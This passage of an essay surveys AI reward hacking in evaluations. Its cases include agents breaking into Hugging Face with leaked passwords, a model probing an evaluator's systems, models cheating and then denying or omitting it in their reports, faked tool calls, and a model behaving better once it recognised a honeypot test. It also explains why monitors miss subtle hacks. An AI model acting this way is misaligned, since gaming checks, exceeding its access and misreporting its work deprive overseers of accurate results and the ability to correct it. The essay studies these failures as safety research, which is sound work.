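Discoveries are also hard to credit to any one agent. One agent set up the main message board, another suggested how to derive the hidden strings, and a third found working Hugging Face passwords on the web and posted them. Most of the others only had to read the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so there was a good chance that at least one would make even an unlikely discovery. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit, 20,000 agents have about an 86% chance of finding it at least once.

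When the agents set up a new message board in July, they may also have been adapting behavior that training had already reinforced. OpenAI reports that agents had been leaving each other notes through the same service since May, and that it trained the research model during that period.

### Why the cases don't establish a trend

These hacks became more elaborate between 2025 and 2026, but they are selected cases and don't measure how often such hacks occur. People tend to write up the most striking hacks, and they have more to choose from as the record grows. The later models also had more opportunity to cheat, since Opus 4.6 could search the web and some of the ExploitGym agents ran for several days.

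A task's difficulty may matter as well as the model's strength. AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible cybersecurity task, so, as in the ExploitGym incident, no honest attempt could have succeeded. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside web service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert. Rogero suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. If so, the gap between a task's difficulty and a model's ability would affect how severely the model cheats as well as how often.

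A fair comparison would give weak and strong models the same tasks, access and time, then score how sophisticated their hacks were. No published study seems to have done this. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) comes fairly close. It gave seven models a quiz in a restricted environment and recorded the share of runs in which each model tried to cheat and the share of those attempts that succeeded. The success rate is closer to a measure of skill, but a model that tries only easy exploits could score higher than one that tries hard ones.

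Roth and colleagues' Wordle games roughly measure how well models find a shortcut, since two of the five models never opened the solution file unless the prompt gave its location. But this could reflect how willing the models were to look for the file rather than how skilled they were at finding it.

### Do models report what they did?

Truthful reporting is easier to measure, because researchers can compare a model's account with the log of its actions. AISI did this in the cybersecurity tests described earlier, in which a monitoring model flagged attempts to break the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for the five models, each based on 475 runs.

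| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences between models from the same developer are small enough to be chance.

When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin writes that most would not admit doing anything wrong. Some models were not hiding the cheating, though, because they described the action accurately but said it was allowed. AISI notes that they may have misunderstood the rules. An overseer can correct such a misunderstanding only if the model reports what it did.

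The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either, because they often cheated without discussing it there. Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write before each action, and it rarely wrote any before actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI had full access to the reasoning of only three of the five models. It also did not report the same tests on older, weaker models, so the results can't show whether truthfulness declines as models get stronger.

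A model can also mislead by leaving something out. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a game against a top chess program would measure "your ability to play chess". The environment included a chess engine, which Astra used in all 20 games. It won 19 and drew one, but never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking. Astra played five more games without the engine and lost.

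Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably interpret the first prompt as allowing them. On that reading, using the engine was not cheating, but the report still left out the most important fact for judging the result. The change in behaviour suggests that Astra would follow the rule once it was clear, even if that meant losing.

METR found that at least 20% of the ExploitGym agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agent had faked, but all the ones METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents mostly wanted to fool the automated scorer, and stated this plainly in their reasoning. They rarely discussed hiding their actions from people, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking, and none that alerted one.

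Misleading reports also occur in ordinary use. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

### Less hacking or less detection?

If cleverer hacks are harder to catch, a fall in the measured hack rate may partly reflect worse detection. The measured rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of hacks that the monitor catches. Suppose an older and a newer model both hack in 10% of attempts, but the monitor catches 90% of the older model's hacks and 45% of the newer one's. The measured rate would be 9% for the older model and 4.5% for the newer one.

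Missed hacks are unlikely to explain the largest differences between models. For them alone to produce Gray Swan's difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the share of hacks detected would have to fall from, say, 90% to 26%. *ImpossibleBench* did find a difference in detection almost that large, between its short and multi-file tasks.

Testing a monitor on known hacks doesn't reveal the hacks that nobody has noticed. AISI estimated its monitor's miss rate by testing it on cheating that people had already identified. If subtle hacks escape both people and the monitor, the true miss rate is higher. Checking random unflagged runs by hand is better but requires a large sample. Thaman checked 50 such runs and found no missed hacks, but up to about 6% of the unflagged runs could still have contained one. That is more than the average hack rate that Thaman's rules detected on the standard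 tasks.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers penalise the hacks that a monitor catches, the hacks it misses are still rewarded. Rogero cites research in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to obscure that reasoning but kept hacking.

A misleading report can also lead a human reviewer to dismiss a correct alarm. This nearly happened to the pseudonymous researcher peralice, whose *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments with planted exploits. Fable cheated in about 10% of runs on average, with almost all the cheating in two environments. Opus 5.5, the next most honest model, cheated in about 30%. When peralice skimmed the flagged runs, they looked like false alarms, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the code used slightly different numbers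 from the descriptions, which materially changed what the solutions did.

But elaborate hacks are not always hard to detect. The agents that used OpenAI's software service as a message board triggered a security alert on 27 June and overloaded the service on 4 July. According to OpenAI, staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The agents had left plenty of evidence, but the people responsible for responding had not understood what it meant.

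### Honeypots that a model can recognise

Honeypots avoid much of the detection problem because evaluators can detect the use of a planted exploit even when the hack is subtle or the model's report is misleading. A fall in the measured rate therefore means that models are using that exploit less. But a model may recognise a honeypot as a test and avoid the planted exploit, while still exploiting flaws that nobody planted.

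To test this, peralice added a line to the start of the prompt in one honeypot environment: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line, but it may sometimes have recognised that it was being tested without the line's help. If it did so in 46% of runs, cheated in 7% of those (its rate with the line), and cheated in 57% of the rest (Fable 5.1's rate), its overall rate would be 34%, which matches the measured rate. Recognition could therefore explain the whole improvement on this task, though the experiment doesn't show that it does.

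There is some evidence that recent models act on the recognition that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's published safety tests of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic searched the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating a situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge linked those signs to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

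Another possible explanation is that Fable 5.2 took the added line, which described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, as a sign that following the intended method mattered more than the score. Clearer rules sharply reduced cheating in several earlier experiments, including ones where the models had no reason to think anyone was watching for it. Comparing the line with one that describes a benchmark of coding speed would help separate the two explanations.

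For a comparison without a planted exploit, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a programming task from a public benchmark whose grader had real flaws, and raised the target score so that it was hard to reach honestly. Fable cheated by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that the grader measured and tailoring its solution to the test data. From these results, peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 misdescribes its work and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that Fable's large improvement is limited to exploits it can recognise as planted.

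That conclusion rests on a couple of days' work and a single task without a honeypot. Gray Swan's results support the same conclusion, since the two models cheated equally often on its ordinary tasks. A stronger test would use many pairs of similar tasks, one with a planted exploit and the other with a flaw the developers left by accident. A model that avoids mainly the honeypots would exploit the accidental flaws much more often than the planted ones. But researchers would again depend on monitors that may miss the subtlest hacks.
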